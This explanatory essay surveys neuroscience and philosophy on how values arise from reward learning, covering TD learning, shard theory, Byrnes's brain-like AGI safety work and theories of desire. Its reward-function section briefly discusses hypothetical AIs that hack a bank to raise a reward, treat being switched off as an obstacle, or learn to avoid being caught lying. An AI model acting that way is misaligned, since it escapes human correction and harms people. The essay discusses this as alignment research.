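If an engineer trains an AI to value trees, the network will probably learn a concept of a tree much like ours. Before training, however, no one knows which parts of the network will encode that concept or how, so no one can write a program in advance that reads the network's state and counts the trees it represents as real. The same problem applies to the genome. It specifies the brain before the brain has learned anything, and the concept of death will not form at a predictable place. Turner therefore infers that no gene can build a detector for thoughts of death, cheating on a partner, or being less important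 than someone else.

Genes can attach reward to signals that occur in a predictable place. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in such a place, so a genetically specified circuit could detect cute faces from their activity and trigger reward. Turner argues that complex human values grow out of simple signals like this one as the brain learns.

Turner argues that genes probably can't rely on a built-in circuit to find each concept in roughly the same place in every brain, because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the cortex. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would fail in blind people, who also care about others. He put the probability that genes can access several such abstract thoughts at about 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

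Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks this argument leaves out what existed before the cortex. Animals without a cortex find food, avoid danger and reproduce, so evolution had already produced elaborate control systems for these goals. The cortex receives signals from these systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. Because the cortex learns to predict its inputs, it has to learn which things in the world cause hunger, fear or arousal, and its concepts become tied to those states. For example, if you imagine a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, your body responds with fear. On this view, the genome doesn't need to specify where the concept of a threat will form, because learning connects the concept to a bodily signal that was there from the start.

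Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed these older systems, but he asked for evidence that the connection extends to abstract ideas. The fear response to an armed stranger doesn't settle this. Other critics cited imprinting as a case of a crude innate detector guiding the brain to a learned concept. A newly hatched chick follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is normally its parent but can be a human or a glider. Turner replied that the detector responds to something the chick can see, and that his argument had never excluded such detectors.

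Pope discussed with Filan an experiment that is harder to explain as crude rewards strengthening behavior. Researchers sprayed very salty water into the mouths of rats, which hated it and ran away. When the researchers then injected the rats with a chemical that imitates severe salt deprivation, the rats immediately went to the sprayer to get more. The sprayer had never given them anything they liked, so past rewards can't explain this. Following Byrnes, Pope suggested that rats have innate circuits for predicting certain sensations, including salt in the mouth. As a rat learns what predicts salt, the salt circuit becomes linked to its learned idea of the sprayer. When the body lacks salt, innate machinery can then make whatever is linked to salt attractive.

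Pope called such links "learned pointers", and they bring his view quite close to Kulveit's. Both now accept that innate circuits can affect learned concepts, as long as a built-in signal accompanies those concepts. They still disagree about how abstract the concepts can be. Pope suggested to Filan that even a tendency toward religion might have a genetic basis in how rewarding a person finds awe. He used similar reasoning to reconcile shard theory with twin studies, which the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had cited against it.

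If a few simple rewards and a lot of learning are enough to produce human values, engineers might be able to produce them in AI the same way. But if those values depend on an old and complicated set of bodily signals, an AI without hunger or fear would lack part of what produced them, even if it learned by the same rule.

### From children to machines

Another essay by Pope and colleagues, *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*, gives the reason for studying people. Humans are the only generally intelligent agents we have observed, and many of them really care about other people, animals and things in the outside world, so something inside them must produce that care. Turner complains that researchers often stop at the observation that evolution selected for kindness, which doesn't explain how a kind person's brain produces kindness.

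Skeptics replied that people care for one another partly because they have similar amounts of power, and that they often treat weaker creatures badly. A very powerful AI might therefore not turn out kind even if it learned as people do. Defenders of the theory pointed to loving parents and to people who give up meat for the sake of animals. They also compared the problem to flight, since no bird can lift a ton but cargo planes fly on the same principles. People vary a good deal in how much they care about others, and narrowing a group of about a thousand down to the most caring person takes only ten halvings. If such weak selection makes a visible difference, the defenders argued, the process behind human kindness could probably produce much more of it. Even if they are right that this is possible, their argument doesn't explain how to make an AI develop that way.

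The essays then compare training an AI with a human lifetime and reject the analogy with evolution. Evolution shaped a learning process, which built each person's values out of their own experience. Engineers likewise choose a network, what it should predict and what to reward, and training, like childhood, forms the AI's values.

Pope told Filan that people and large language models already learn in strikingly similar ways. People learn most of what they know by predicting their sensory input, with some reinforcement learning. Large language models learn mostly by predicting text, followed by a smaller amount of reinforcement learning that steers what they do. He also cited research in which developers marked good and bad text from the start of training, which he thought resembled how our reward circuitry is active throughout life.

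Pope also had a more ambitious reason for copying human learning. We don't fully know what human values are, so we can't write down everything an AI should get right. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colors better than a second painter would, but the painter also reproduces the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. Repeating the process that made something can preserve features that nobody thought to measure. Filan pointed out that a camera gives finer control over what it does capture, and asked why engineers shouldn't find a way to give an AI whatever goal they want. Pope doubted that any such method exists.

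The analogy would be weaker if people learned their values through something that AI systems lack, and Pope conceded that other features of the brain play a part. Babies probably pay special attention to things that look like faces, which affects what they learn most about. The distances between brain areas make some things easier to learn than others, and random noise in neurons may affect how a person generalizes. Turner likewise expects the details of a reinforcement learning setup to substantially affect the values that form. Christiano went further and called the human case "pretty weak evidence", because brains do much more than search for behavior that brings reward. He doubted that reinforcement could explain why people fear death or want their children to succeed.

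Even shard theory's defenders don't claim that learning like a human automatically gives an AI human values. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, describes a research program on how an agent's values depend on its reinforcement schedule, meaning what it gets rewarded for and when. An AI that learned exactly as a child does, but was rewarded for selling advertisements, would form shards about selling advertisements. Shard theory therefore agrees that a shared learning rule doesn't determine which values form.

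### Values learned from language

Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and machine learning, borrows from shard theory but gives reward a much smaller role. He accepts the usual account that dopamine carries reward prediction errors to deep brain structures, and he agrees that reinforcement builds shards. But he thinks values like honesty and fairness are mainly concepts that people learn from language, through the same kind of prediction that teaches them what a chair is.

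According to Millidge, hunger strongly favors some actions over others, but a person who is fed, warm and safe receives few strong innate rewards and still has to decide what to do all day. Such a person falls back on asking what they *should* do. The answer comes from their world model, which has absorbed ideas about good behavior from parents, friends and books. People talk about values constantly, so these ideas become prominent in the model. Reward acts mainly afterward, when praise and blame attach good or bad feelings to existing concepts and help turn them into habits.

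Millidge pictures concepts as points in a space where related concepts are close together. A good feeling about one concept spreads to its neighbors, and hearing two concepts mentioned together moves them closer. Repeating a slogan next to things people already like can therefore make people like the slogan too. He uses this to explain propaganda and why people's opinions on unrelated political questions tend to be correlated.

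The two accounts explain changes in values differently. Someone may adopt a new moral view after reading a book, without any obvious reward. In Millidge's account, the book rearranges the person's concepts, and their feelings follow. Under shard theory, the change would have to come from shards that earlier rewards had built, perhaps a wish to be fair or to be someone others admire. The juice example fits shard theory better, since a baby doesn't need language to want juice. Millidge says his proposal goes well beyond the evidence and is almost certainly wrong in many details.

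Millidge's view also leads him to a different expectation about AI, that a language model will form concepts of human values much like ours and form them better as it grows. He expects this because the model learns from what people write, by a kind of prediction he considers similar to the brain's. He is least certain whether reinforcement learning makes the model act on those concepts or just teaches it to behave as if it did. His expectation about the concepts depends on the text and on learning by prediction, so it would hold even if dopamine neurons had never shown a TD error.

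## The view that the reward function decides

Millidge thinks reward plays a small part in forming adult values, while Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher who wanted to soften Turner's claim about reward, thinks it plays the decisive part. Byrnes studies how to make brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is AI that can do roughly everything human minds can do, and a brain-like version, which nobody has built, would learn and plan in much the way brains do. Byrnes uses neuroscience to predict how it would work, but he thinks that by default it wouldn't care about what people care about.

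### A part that learns and a part that steers

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which Byrnes revised in January 2026, sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. A region learns from scratch if its output is useless early in life and becomes useful only through experience. He thinks more than 90 percent of the brain by volume learns this way, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and he calls these regions the learning subsystem. Genes still specify how they learn and how they connect. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which includes the innate reward circuitry.

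Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the dull, specific code in tax software that attaches one form for certain states and another for sums above $500,000. Evolution has built similar rules into each species. When an animal is undernourished, for example, innate circuits make it feel hungry, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduce fertility and sensitivity to pain. Some rules work without learning. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a diving bird, and a mouse that had to learn this by experience might not survive its first attack.

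Such a rule can't rely on the visual cortex to spot the bird because the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it, as Turner argued about thoughts of death. Byrnes concludes that the steering subsystem needs its own senses. It has the superior colliculus, in the brainstem, for vision and part of the medulla, lower down, for taste.

The two subsystems explain how similar learning machinery can produce animals with very different goals. A squirrel's cortex and a human cortex learn in roughly the same way, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status. Byrnes attributes this difference mainly to the reward signals each cortex receives from the brain regions below it.

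### Where he thinks desires come from

The division resembles a discredited idea, popular since the 1960s, that a primitive "lizard brain" supplies our urges and a newer cortex supplies our better selves. Byrnes rejects the evolutionary story because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of both parts. He also rejects the split between low and high motives, arguing that hunger, curiosity and a wish for justice all come "directly or indirectly" from a reward function centered on the hypothalamus and brainstem.

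Wanting to get out of debt can't be an innate drive, because no circuit in the brainstem represents debt. Byrnes thinks explicit goals like this one grow indirectly out of innate drives, combined with what a person has learned about the world. His claim is therefore about where the motivation originates, and it leaves plenty for experience to determine.

Byrnes offers several arguments for this view in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his summary of the 2026 revision. If the programmers of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, set every reward to zero, he writes, it would make random moves forever and would never start fighting for justice. He also cites research in rodents that found small groups of hypothalamic cells that control aggression and others that control parenting and social behavior. His third argument uses David Hume's principle that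 no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The cortex on its own learns only to predict what it will sense, so he argues that it can't arrive at an "ought" without help.

These three arguments differ in strength. MuZero shows what happens to a reward-driven algorithm when the reward disappears, but this settles the matter only if people are reward-driven in the same way. Friston's group simulated a car that got up a hill without a reward term. Hume's principle is about which statements follow from which, but Byrnes needs a claim about what causes a brain to act. A prediction might move someone to act without implying that they should. The rodent findings are the best evidence of the three because they come from experiments, but they show that the hypothalamus takes part in caring for young, not that every kind of care starts there.

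Byrnes's most useful evidence may be about people who know what is right and don't care. He has known a few high-functioning sociopaths well, and says they understood language, science and other people, and could answer questions about honor or justice correctly, but the answers didn't motivate them. This is only personal testimony, but if it's accurate, it counts against Millidge's view that values like honesty are mainly concepts we learn from language, because these people had the concepts.

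### How a crude signal could reach a learned idea

If the steering subsystem contains only simple rules, it is hard to see how it could make anyone ashamed of a mistake at work. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who supports Byrnes's picture, discusses this problem in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in *Asterisk* magazine. He imagines embarrassing himself in front of a scientist whose work he admires. Nothing in his brainstem represents a scientist or admiration, but he feels ashamed anyway.

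As a solution, Byrnes proposes a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one sits in the learning subsystem, probably in or near the striatum, and learns to predict one thing that the steering subsystem is about to do, such as raise goosebumps, start crying or flee. At first it receives input from many cortical neurons, but inputs that don't help it predict lose their influence. After enough experience, a thought can set off the prediction, which then reaches innate circuits that could not have recognized the thought itself. This is a more detailed version of the "learned pointers" that Pope used to explain the rats and the salt.

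Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. He thinks an innate circuit triggers laughter when an animal detects a hint of danger but is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor for laughter would then learn which situations precede it, and these could eventually include abstract ones, such as an awkward remark at a dinner party. Experimenters have found laughter circuits in tickled rats, but the idea that people learn to laugh at abstract situations this way is a hypothesis.

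Ullman, Harari and Dorfman simulated part of this kind of process in a 2012 model, described by Marblestone, of how an infant might learn about hands and gaze. The model starts with a simple detector for events in which one thing makes another move, and it labels whatever caused the motion a hand. It also has an innate face detector that directs its attention to the eyes. By assuming that eyes tend to look toward hands, it learns to tell where someone is looking. So a program can learn a fairly sophisticated concept from a crude innate cue, though it is less clear whether it could learn a concept like loyalty this way.

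### Filling the slot

Programmers who build a brain-like AGI will have what Byrnes calls a "reward function slot" in their code, and they can put any reward function in it. He expects that the wrong one would produce an agent that is callously indifferent to whether people live or die. The learning rule would not prevent this, because it works with any reward function.

He sorts the possible contents into three groups. The first contains drives that may be necessary for intelligence to develop, and curiosity is his main candidate. The second contains all the other drives people are born with, such as the social instincts he thinks lie behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness. The third contains drives no animal has had, such as a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account.

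Byrnes expects developers to combine the first group with the third. The system won't work without curiosity, and a reward for a growing bank balance is easy to write and will do what developers want until the system is capable enough to hack the bank. The system doesn't need social instincts to work. His evidence is again sociopaths, along with people with autism or schizophrenia, whose social drives differ from the usual ones and from each other's but who are all generally intelligent. If he is right, an AI could match our intelligence and learn the way we do without acquiring any of the drives that make us decent to each other.

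Developers choose a training environment as well as a reward function. Byrnes compares this environment to a childhood, but he doesn't expect it to matter for long. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, and he thinks it would settle into whatever habits suited its reward function and the real world, much as grown children who move to a distant city drop habits their parents taught them.

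This is the boldest part of his position, and the TD formula only partly supports it. With enough experience of every state, a learner's final estimates don't depend on its initial ones, so the effects of its childhood would indeed disappear. But as Turner's example of the untried drug showed, a learner that avoids a situation never corrects its estimate of that situation. Early habits could last a long time if they kept an agent away from the experiences that would change them, as shard theory predicts.

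### Reward function design

Byrnes wants researchers to treat the choice of reward function as its own field. His 2026 revision recommends it as a research program and gives it a priority of four stars out of five, or five if the work is aimed directly at making AI care about people. He says developers now rely on trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like it, they switch it off and change the reward. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle.

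*We need a field of Reward Function Design* uses a small example to show why choosing a reward function is difficult. Punishing an AI for lying is in practice the same reward function as punishing it for getting caught lying, because the punishment can arrive only when someone or something detects the lie. Yet the first sounds like a good idea and the second sounds like a bad one.

Byrnes names a few existing ideas that the field could start from: curiosity, reward shaping and inverse reinforcement learning. Curiosity rewards an agent for finding new or surprising things, and it helped programs make progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where earlier ones had failed. Byrnes suspects that an AGI would need this drive only early in training, and could later seek out information because it had learned that information is useful. But curiosity alone has no direction, and he worries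 that a purely curious agent might spend eternity studying the shapes of clouds. Human newborns seem to innately attend to faces and speech, and he thinks an AGI may need something similar, which could be as simple as a program that recognizes whether a sound is human language.

None of the three would make an AI care about anyone. A curious agent may find people fascinating and still not mind what happens to them. The safe kind of reward shaping can't introduce a new aim, and inverse reinforcement learning usually finds many reward functions that fit the same behavior. Byrnes agrees that the field is primitive. He'd like to give an AI a drive to do whatever its human supervisor wants, but notes that nobody knows how to write one.

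In *Reward Function Design*, a companion essay, Byrnes says human social instincts seem to prove that a reward function can produce agents that aren't ruthless. The proof depends on his claim that our kindness starts in the reward function. If part of it came from somewhere else, such as innate structure in the cortex or the way people raise children, copying the reward function might not be enough to reproduce it.

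### Marblestone and the cell types

Marblestone fits the same idea into a wider account of AI research. He says that a learning system has three ingredients, its architecture, learning rule and training signals, and that engineers have largely mastered the first two. He calls the training signals, meaning what the system gets rewarded or corrected for, "deeply underexplored". In 2016, he made the related suggestion that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals for different parts of the cortex. He mentions the dopamine match in his essay as an early success for brain-inspired AI, but he wants to learn from the brain how it decides what to reward.

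Marblestone's example is birdsong. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it, with no food or drink involved. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals and the song stops changing. If he is right that the bird's innate circuits set up this comparison, a reward function can be far more elaborate than a list of pleasant tastes.

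Marblestone cites counts of cell types as evidence that the steering subsystem is complicated enough to do such things. In 2023, several groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sorted neurons by which genes are active in them. They found thousands of types, with the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists had long expected the greatest variety in the cortex, where one estimate put the number of types as high as 1,000.

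Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain this with Byrnes's two subsystems. For each region of the mouse brain, they compared the number of neurons with the number of cell types in one of the atlases. They describe the relation as a power law,

T = c × N^b

where N is the number of neurons, T the number of types and c a constant. If b is below 1, types increase more slowly than neurons, and if b is above 1 they increase faster. Chen and Macosko report the slower kind of growth for the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, and the faster kind for the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum, another deep region. To see how much this matters, take exponents of 0.2 and 1.2, chosen only for illustration. A region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types in the first case and about 16 times as many in the second.

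Their explanation is that the cortex grows by repeating the same small unit, as an engineer enlarges a neural network without rewriting its code. What a patch of cortex does depends mostly on its inputs. This could explain how the human cortex came to be twice the size of a chimpanzee's in about six million years. The steering areas can't grow this way, because each reflex or drive needs its own circuit. As evidence that these circuits produce motives, Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular cell groups made rodents thirsty or itchy. They also cite cases of people who felt despair, shame or great generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus.

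The atlases are solid evidence that the two sets of regions are built differently, but much weaker evidence about rewards. One of Chen and Macosko's examples is swallowing, which isn't a value but requires circuits that coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. Some unknown share of the variety of cell types in the brainstem must serve reflexes like this one, so we can't judge how rich the reward function is by counting cell types.

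The preprint also hasn't been peer reviewed, and it gives Byrnes less independent support than it might seem to. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. They also thank Marblestone, whose essay cites an earlier paper by Chen and colleagues.

### What critics dispute

Many researchers don't accept that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think it contains innate modules for particular kinds of thinking. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network and think a baby's cortex starts out with useful abilities that experience then adjusts. A reader of Byrnes's essay on reward function design applied this to driving, which a person can learn in about 30 hours. The reader argued that humans learn so fast because of what evolution and childhood have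 already given them, not because of better reward functions.

Byrnes replies that evolution played a different role. In fruit flies, smell signals go both to a region that learns from scratch and to one that handles innate reactions, and he has found a report of two similar pathways in a tiny worm. Two pathways fit his view better than a single one that starts with innate skills and then adapts, though he says he is no expert on worms. This evidence doesn't show that the human cortex starts out blank, and the dispute is far from settled. If the critics are right that babies are born with some concepts already in the cortex, Byrnes is wrong to trace every desire to the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning rule still wouldn't determine values, because they would depend on those inborn concepts as well as on the reward function.

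The theory also has a large gap, since nobody has identified the rewards behind human kindness. Byrnes has spent years on the question and has what he calls a sketch. Marblestone says that the hypotheses are not fully worked out, either as biology or as algorithms, and that testing them would take very large brain-mapping projects. He also warns that a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not help anyone steer a superintelligent AI. They see the gap as a reason to do the research, which is fair, but for now developers can't use the theory to work out what reward function to write.

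Finally, the theory is about brain-like AGI, not the AI systems people use today. Byrnes says that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating human text, and that what makes them follow instructions sensibly won't carry over to brain-like AGI. He calls the two "profoundly different algorithm classes". Marblestone accepts that if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

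One commenter on Byrnes's essay thought the line was less sharp. Developers now use more reinforcement learning to train language models, and some produce the reward by having a second model judge answers against written principles. Someone has to choose those principles, which is much the same problem as choosing a reward function. The comparison has limits, because a model that has already read a vast amount of human writing may react to a given reward very differently from a system that starts from nothing.

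### What the theory needs from TD learning

Byrnes does use a variant of TD learning. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, he proposes that the brain has many predictors, each of which learns to anticipate one signal. One might predict the release of digestive enzymes and another a racing heart. Only one of them serves as a value function. All of them learn partly from their own later predictions, which is the central idea of TD learning, and he thinks dopamine neurons carry the signals that correct the predictions.

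He also changes the rule itself. In the textbook version, a state's value is the expected sum of future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain predicts something closer to the next reward, whenever it comes. An innate circuit sometimes delivers a verdict, g, on how good things are at the moment, and the rest of the time the brain trusts its own latest prediction. If we leave out discounting, as he does, the error is then

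g − V(now), when there is a verdict

V(next) − V(now), when there is none

Byrnes bases his rule on how people remember pain. Suppose a stubbed toe gives a reward of −1 for every second it hurts. A learner that adds up rewards would come to treat a 40-second pain as twice as bad as a 20-second one. Byrnes says he doesn't experience them that way and couldn't tell you five minutes later which was which. His rule gives both a value of −1.

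When a trial has a single reward at the end, as with the light and the drop of juice, the two rules give the same errors, so recordings from such a task can't show which rule the brain uses. Byrnes says the choice of rule matters little for the big picture.

If brains did no TD learning, he would lose his account of the predictors and would need another explanation of how people work toward delayed rewards. He discusses someone who is cold and walks upstairs to put on a sweater. The thought of the sweater stays in mind all the way up, so the brain could link the pleasure of warmth to that thought in a single step, without passing it back from one stair to the next. A learner that waited for the outcome could also make this link. The two subsystems, the slot and the danger of filling it badly would all remain.

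Byrnes's theory does require some form of learning from reward. Neuroscientists dispute whether the brain does even this, and Byrnes says the answer depends on how reinforcement learning is defined. If the term covers only the algorithms in current AI papers, he agrees that the brain doesn't do it. His theory needs only the older sense from psychology, in which animals tend to repeat whatever has turned out well for them.

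## Theories that identify desire with a quantity in the learning rule

Most of Byrnes's theory would hold without TD learning. The views that depend most on the match between dopamine and TD learning are those of philosophers who identify a desire with a state of the system that computes the reward prediction error. On their theories, to want something is to treat it as a reward or to predict reward from it. An AI with the same kind of system might then have desires in the same sense that people do.

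### Desire as reward

Many philosophers hold that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn objected with the case of a man who turns on every radio he comes across. The man gets no pleasure from this and can't say why he does it, and it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on.

In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), Nomy Arpaly and Tim Schroeder look for whatever normally causes people to act on purpose, and they find it in the brain's reward system. On their theory, to desire something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward, where a reward is anything that triggers reinforcement learning. Their example is Juan, a beginning dancer, who steps back to match his partner and sees his partner smile. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile, or more likely something it stood for, such as approval.

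People keep their desires while they sleep, so a desire can't be an episode of learning. Arpaly and Schroeder take a desire to be a standing feature of how the system is organized. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Jeremy Pober (2025) compares this to a light bulb that stays wired to its switch when the light is off.

The theory depends on a method called natural kindism, which starts from the job a mental state does and looks for what does that job in the brain. Desire's job is to cause intentional action. If much the same thing does this across people, or across species, then desire is that thing. If several different things do it, we may have to drop the concept, as a scientist might drop the word "jade" on finding that it covers two minerals. Schroeder located the reward system in the midbrain dopamine neurons and the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the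 striatum, so his account of desire depends on what those cells do.

### Desire as predicted reward

Pober accepts the method but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong quantity. The system tracks both the reward an animal is receiving and the reward it expects. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the reward being received, roughly r in the TD equation, while Pober identifies it with the expected reward, roughly V.

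He motivates the change with two cases. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting, but she tries them so as not to upset her host, loves them, and orders them from then on. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and it turns out to be far too sweet. With a reward of 1 for something delicious, the two theories compare like this:

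| Case | Predicted | Received | Error | Reward theory | Pober's revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge, frog legs | 0 | 1 | +1 | She wanted them all along | She came to want them at dinner |
| Homer, candy bar | 1 | 0 | −1 | He hadn't wanted one since childhood | He wanted it |

Arpaly and Schroeder can explain away these verdicts. Perhaps Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, and Homer wanted a certain taste and was wrong about where to find it. Pober's argument doesn't depend on intuitions about Marge and Homer, however.

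His main argument is that a desire must be active before the desired thing arrives, because it has to help cause the action that gets it. Received reward changes only once the thing arrives, while predicted reward changes as soon as a cue appears, as it did when the light came on for Schultz's monkeys.

Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this option because a prediction can be true or false and a desire can't. Pober replies, borrowing from the philosopher Bence Nanay, that the difference lies in what we do with a state. Someone can believe it will be sunny tomorrow and also want it to be. If it rains, they should give up the belief, but the desire gives them a reason to change the weather if they could.

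The choice between the two theories affects how we judge people with addictions. Suppose a drug brings a reward of 1, but its effect on the brain keeps the predicted reward at 3. On the original theory, the person's desire has a strength of 1 and the rest of the pull comes from something else. Arpaly and Schroeder blame people only for what their desires reveal, so they conclude that addiction makes a person less blameworthy. On Pober's theory, the whole pull is desire, so that excuse fails, though there may be others.

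Pober's argument from timing is a good one, but identifying desire with predicted reward has a problem that identifying it with received reward avoids. As he describes the system, signals from inside the body feed into the calculation of received reward but not of expected reward. A monkey that is full but thirsty therefore still predicts reward from a light that used to signal food, and his theory seems to imply that it wants food. The rats that ran to the salt sprayer are a harder case. The sprayer had only ever given them a bad taste, so their learned prediction should have been negative, yet they plainly wanted the salt. Pober could answer that an animal can also work out a new prediction, but then he has to say which prediction counts as the desire.

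In *Reinforcement learning*, Julia Haas, a philosopher at DeepMind, proposes that to desire something is to unconsciously attribute either reward or expected value to it. Drinking coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans isn't, but grinding has expected value because it leads to coffee. Her account therefore covers things we want as means to something else, which Arpaly and Schroeder set aside. She also suggests that philosophers might eventually replace the notion of desire with reward and expected value.

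### Preferences as the critic's estimates

A similar idea has been proposed in AI safety for engineering purposes. In the actor-critic design, the critic learns V, an estimate of future reward, and the actor learns what to do. On this proposal, human preferences are largely a critic's estimates of future reward, even for something as abstract as freedom. In one experiment that supporters cite, monkeys' dopamine neurons responded when the animals were about to learn how much water was coming, although knowing did not change the amount. Brain scans of people show similar responses to money and to approval. But the precise recordings come from animals predicting rewards a few seconds ahead, not from people thinking about freedom.

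If the proposal is right, engineers could shape an AI's values by prompting it to think about human flourishing and then strengthening the connections from whatever concepts were active into the critic. This would be more direct than rewarding good behavior and guessing what the system had learned from it.

One commenter objected that heroin would excite his reward system enormously, but he doesn't want any. He thought his avoidance was stored in the actor, as a result of his whole life so far. The proposal's defender answered that the critic had trained that actor, and that the critic of anyone who thinks ahead to withdrawal will give the outcome a very low value. The example is a stronger objection to the reward theory. That theory seems to imply that a person who has never tried heroin wants it, just as Marge wanted frog legs. Pober's theory doesn't imply this if the person predicts no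 reward from heroin.

Another commenter worried that a critic able to value any idea could reward itself for imagining things. An animal that enjoyed thinking about meat as much as eating it would starve. The defender replied that imagined rewards are weaker than real ones, and that the animal would learn to daydream less after going hungry. The commenter thought the critic needed firmer anchoring in basic survival needs, perhaps along with innate social motives. On that view, explaining what people value again depends on identifying the innate rewards.

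### Machines with desires

The reward theory requires neither consciousness nor a body that moves, so a machine can more easily count as having desires. Patrick Butlin makes a related claim about agency in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, arguing that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents but systems trained by supervised learning, meaning on examples of correct outputs, are not. Both learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's later effects. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment have a richer form of agency than those that don't.

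Others think such theories attribute desire too readily. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, describes DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as intuitively not "really caring" about anything, and proposes that complex desires must be built from simpler ones. On that view, a learning rule and a reward for winning would not be enough to make a system care about winning.

If the generous view is right, learners A and B from the fork in the path both have desires because both run the TD rule. A would want food, and B would want company more than food. On each of these theories, sharing a learning system with us could be evidence that a machine wants something, but what it wants would depend on what it finds rewarding.

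A record of prediction errors wouldn't settle the matter either. The shaped B, with its extra reward for heading toward food, makes the same updates as the ordinary B. Yet on the reward theory, the shaped B wants to approach the food and is averse to reaching it, while the ordinary B wants the food. Pober's theory also gives them different desires, because after enough trips the shaped B predicts −0.8 at the food, where it loses the bonus, and the ordinary B predicts 0.2. So even if desires are part of the learning system, as these theories hold, the dopamine signal wouldn't reveal them.

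A theory that equates desire with reward doesn't show that human reward is the right thing for an AI to learn from or promote. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin points out that people value things in many different ways and assesses human reward functions as only one possible target for alignment.

### A rival account that looks backward

These theories all assume that the brain has the kind of system they describe. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) challenges the standard reading of the dopamine signal. The paper proposes that an animal learns mainly when something important happens, by looking back in memory for what came before it. In its model, called ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine signals that the present event's causes are worth learning.

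The difference between looking forward and looking backward is easiest to see by counting. Start with ten tones, each followed by a drop of sugar water. Then add either ten drops that no tone announces, or ten tones that no drop follows:

| Experience | Tones followed by sugar | Drops preceded by a tone |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pairings | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Plus ten unannounced drops | 10 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
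| Plus ten tones without sugar | 10 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the backward figure by the number of drops and dividing by the number of tones gives the forward figure. For the second row, this is 0.5 × 20/10 = 1. An animal that learns the backward figure can therefore still predict drops from tones. The full model uses rates of events over time and subtracts what chance alone would produce.

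Jeong and colleagues compared the two accounts in eleven tests on mice, measuring dopamine with a fluorescent sensor in the nucleus accumbens core, a part of the striatum where support for the TD reading was strongest. In the simplest test, mice with no laboratory experience got drops of sugar water at random moments, on average every 12 seconds. A TD learner's error should be largest for the first drops and then shrink slightly as the animal comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they hadn't needed to learn that sugar was good. The response was also larger after a longer wait, when a TD learner's error should be smaller. This pattern lasted for more than 800 drops.

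In other tests, mice heard a tone and received sugar three seconds later. When the researchers lengthened the delay to nine seconds, discounting should have reduced the dopamine response to the tone. The mice learned the new timing quickly, but the response hardly changed. When the sugar stopped, the mice stopped licking, but the tone still produced a dopamine response long afterward. Adding unannounced drops of sugar reduced the response faster than withholding sugar did, as the table's last column would suggest.

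The last three tests concerned how learning spreads from a reward to earlier cues. Jeong and colleagues saw no dopamine burst moving gradually from the sugar to the tone. In a sequence of two tones followed by sugar, responses to both tones grew together at first, although a TD learner should learn about the later one first. They then used light to silence dopamine neurons from the second tone until the sugar. Their TD simulation predicted that mice would fail to learn the task, but every mouse learned it.

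### The replies

In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, the Harvard neuroscientist Naoshige Uchida replied that TD learning is a broad class of models and that Jeong and colleagues had tested only simple ones. Versions with suitable parameters or modifications explain some of the data. Jeong and colleagues had conceded part of this, writing that they couldn't rule out every assumption about how a brain divides time into states. They consider this flexibility a fault in the theory, because a model that can take any form can't be refuted.

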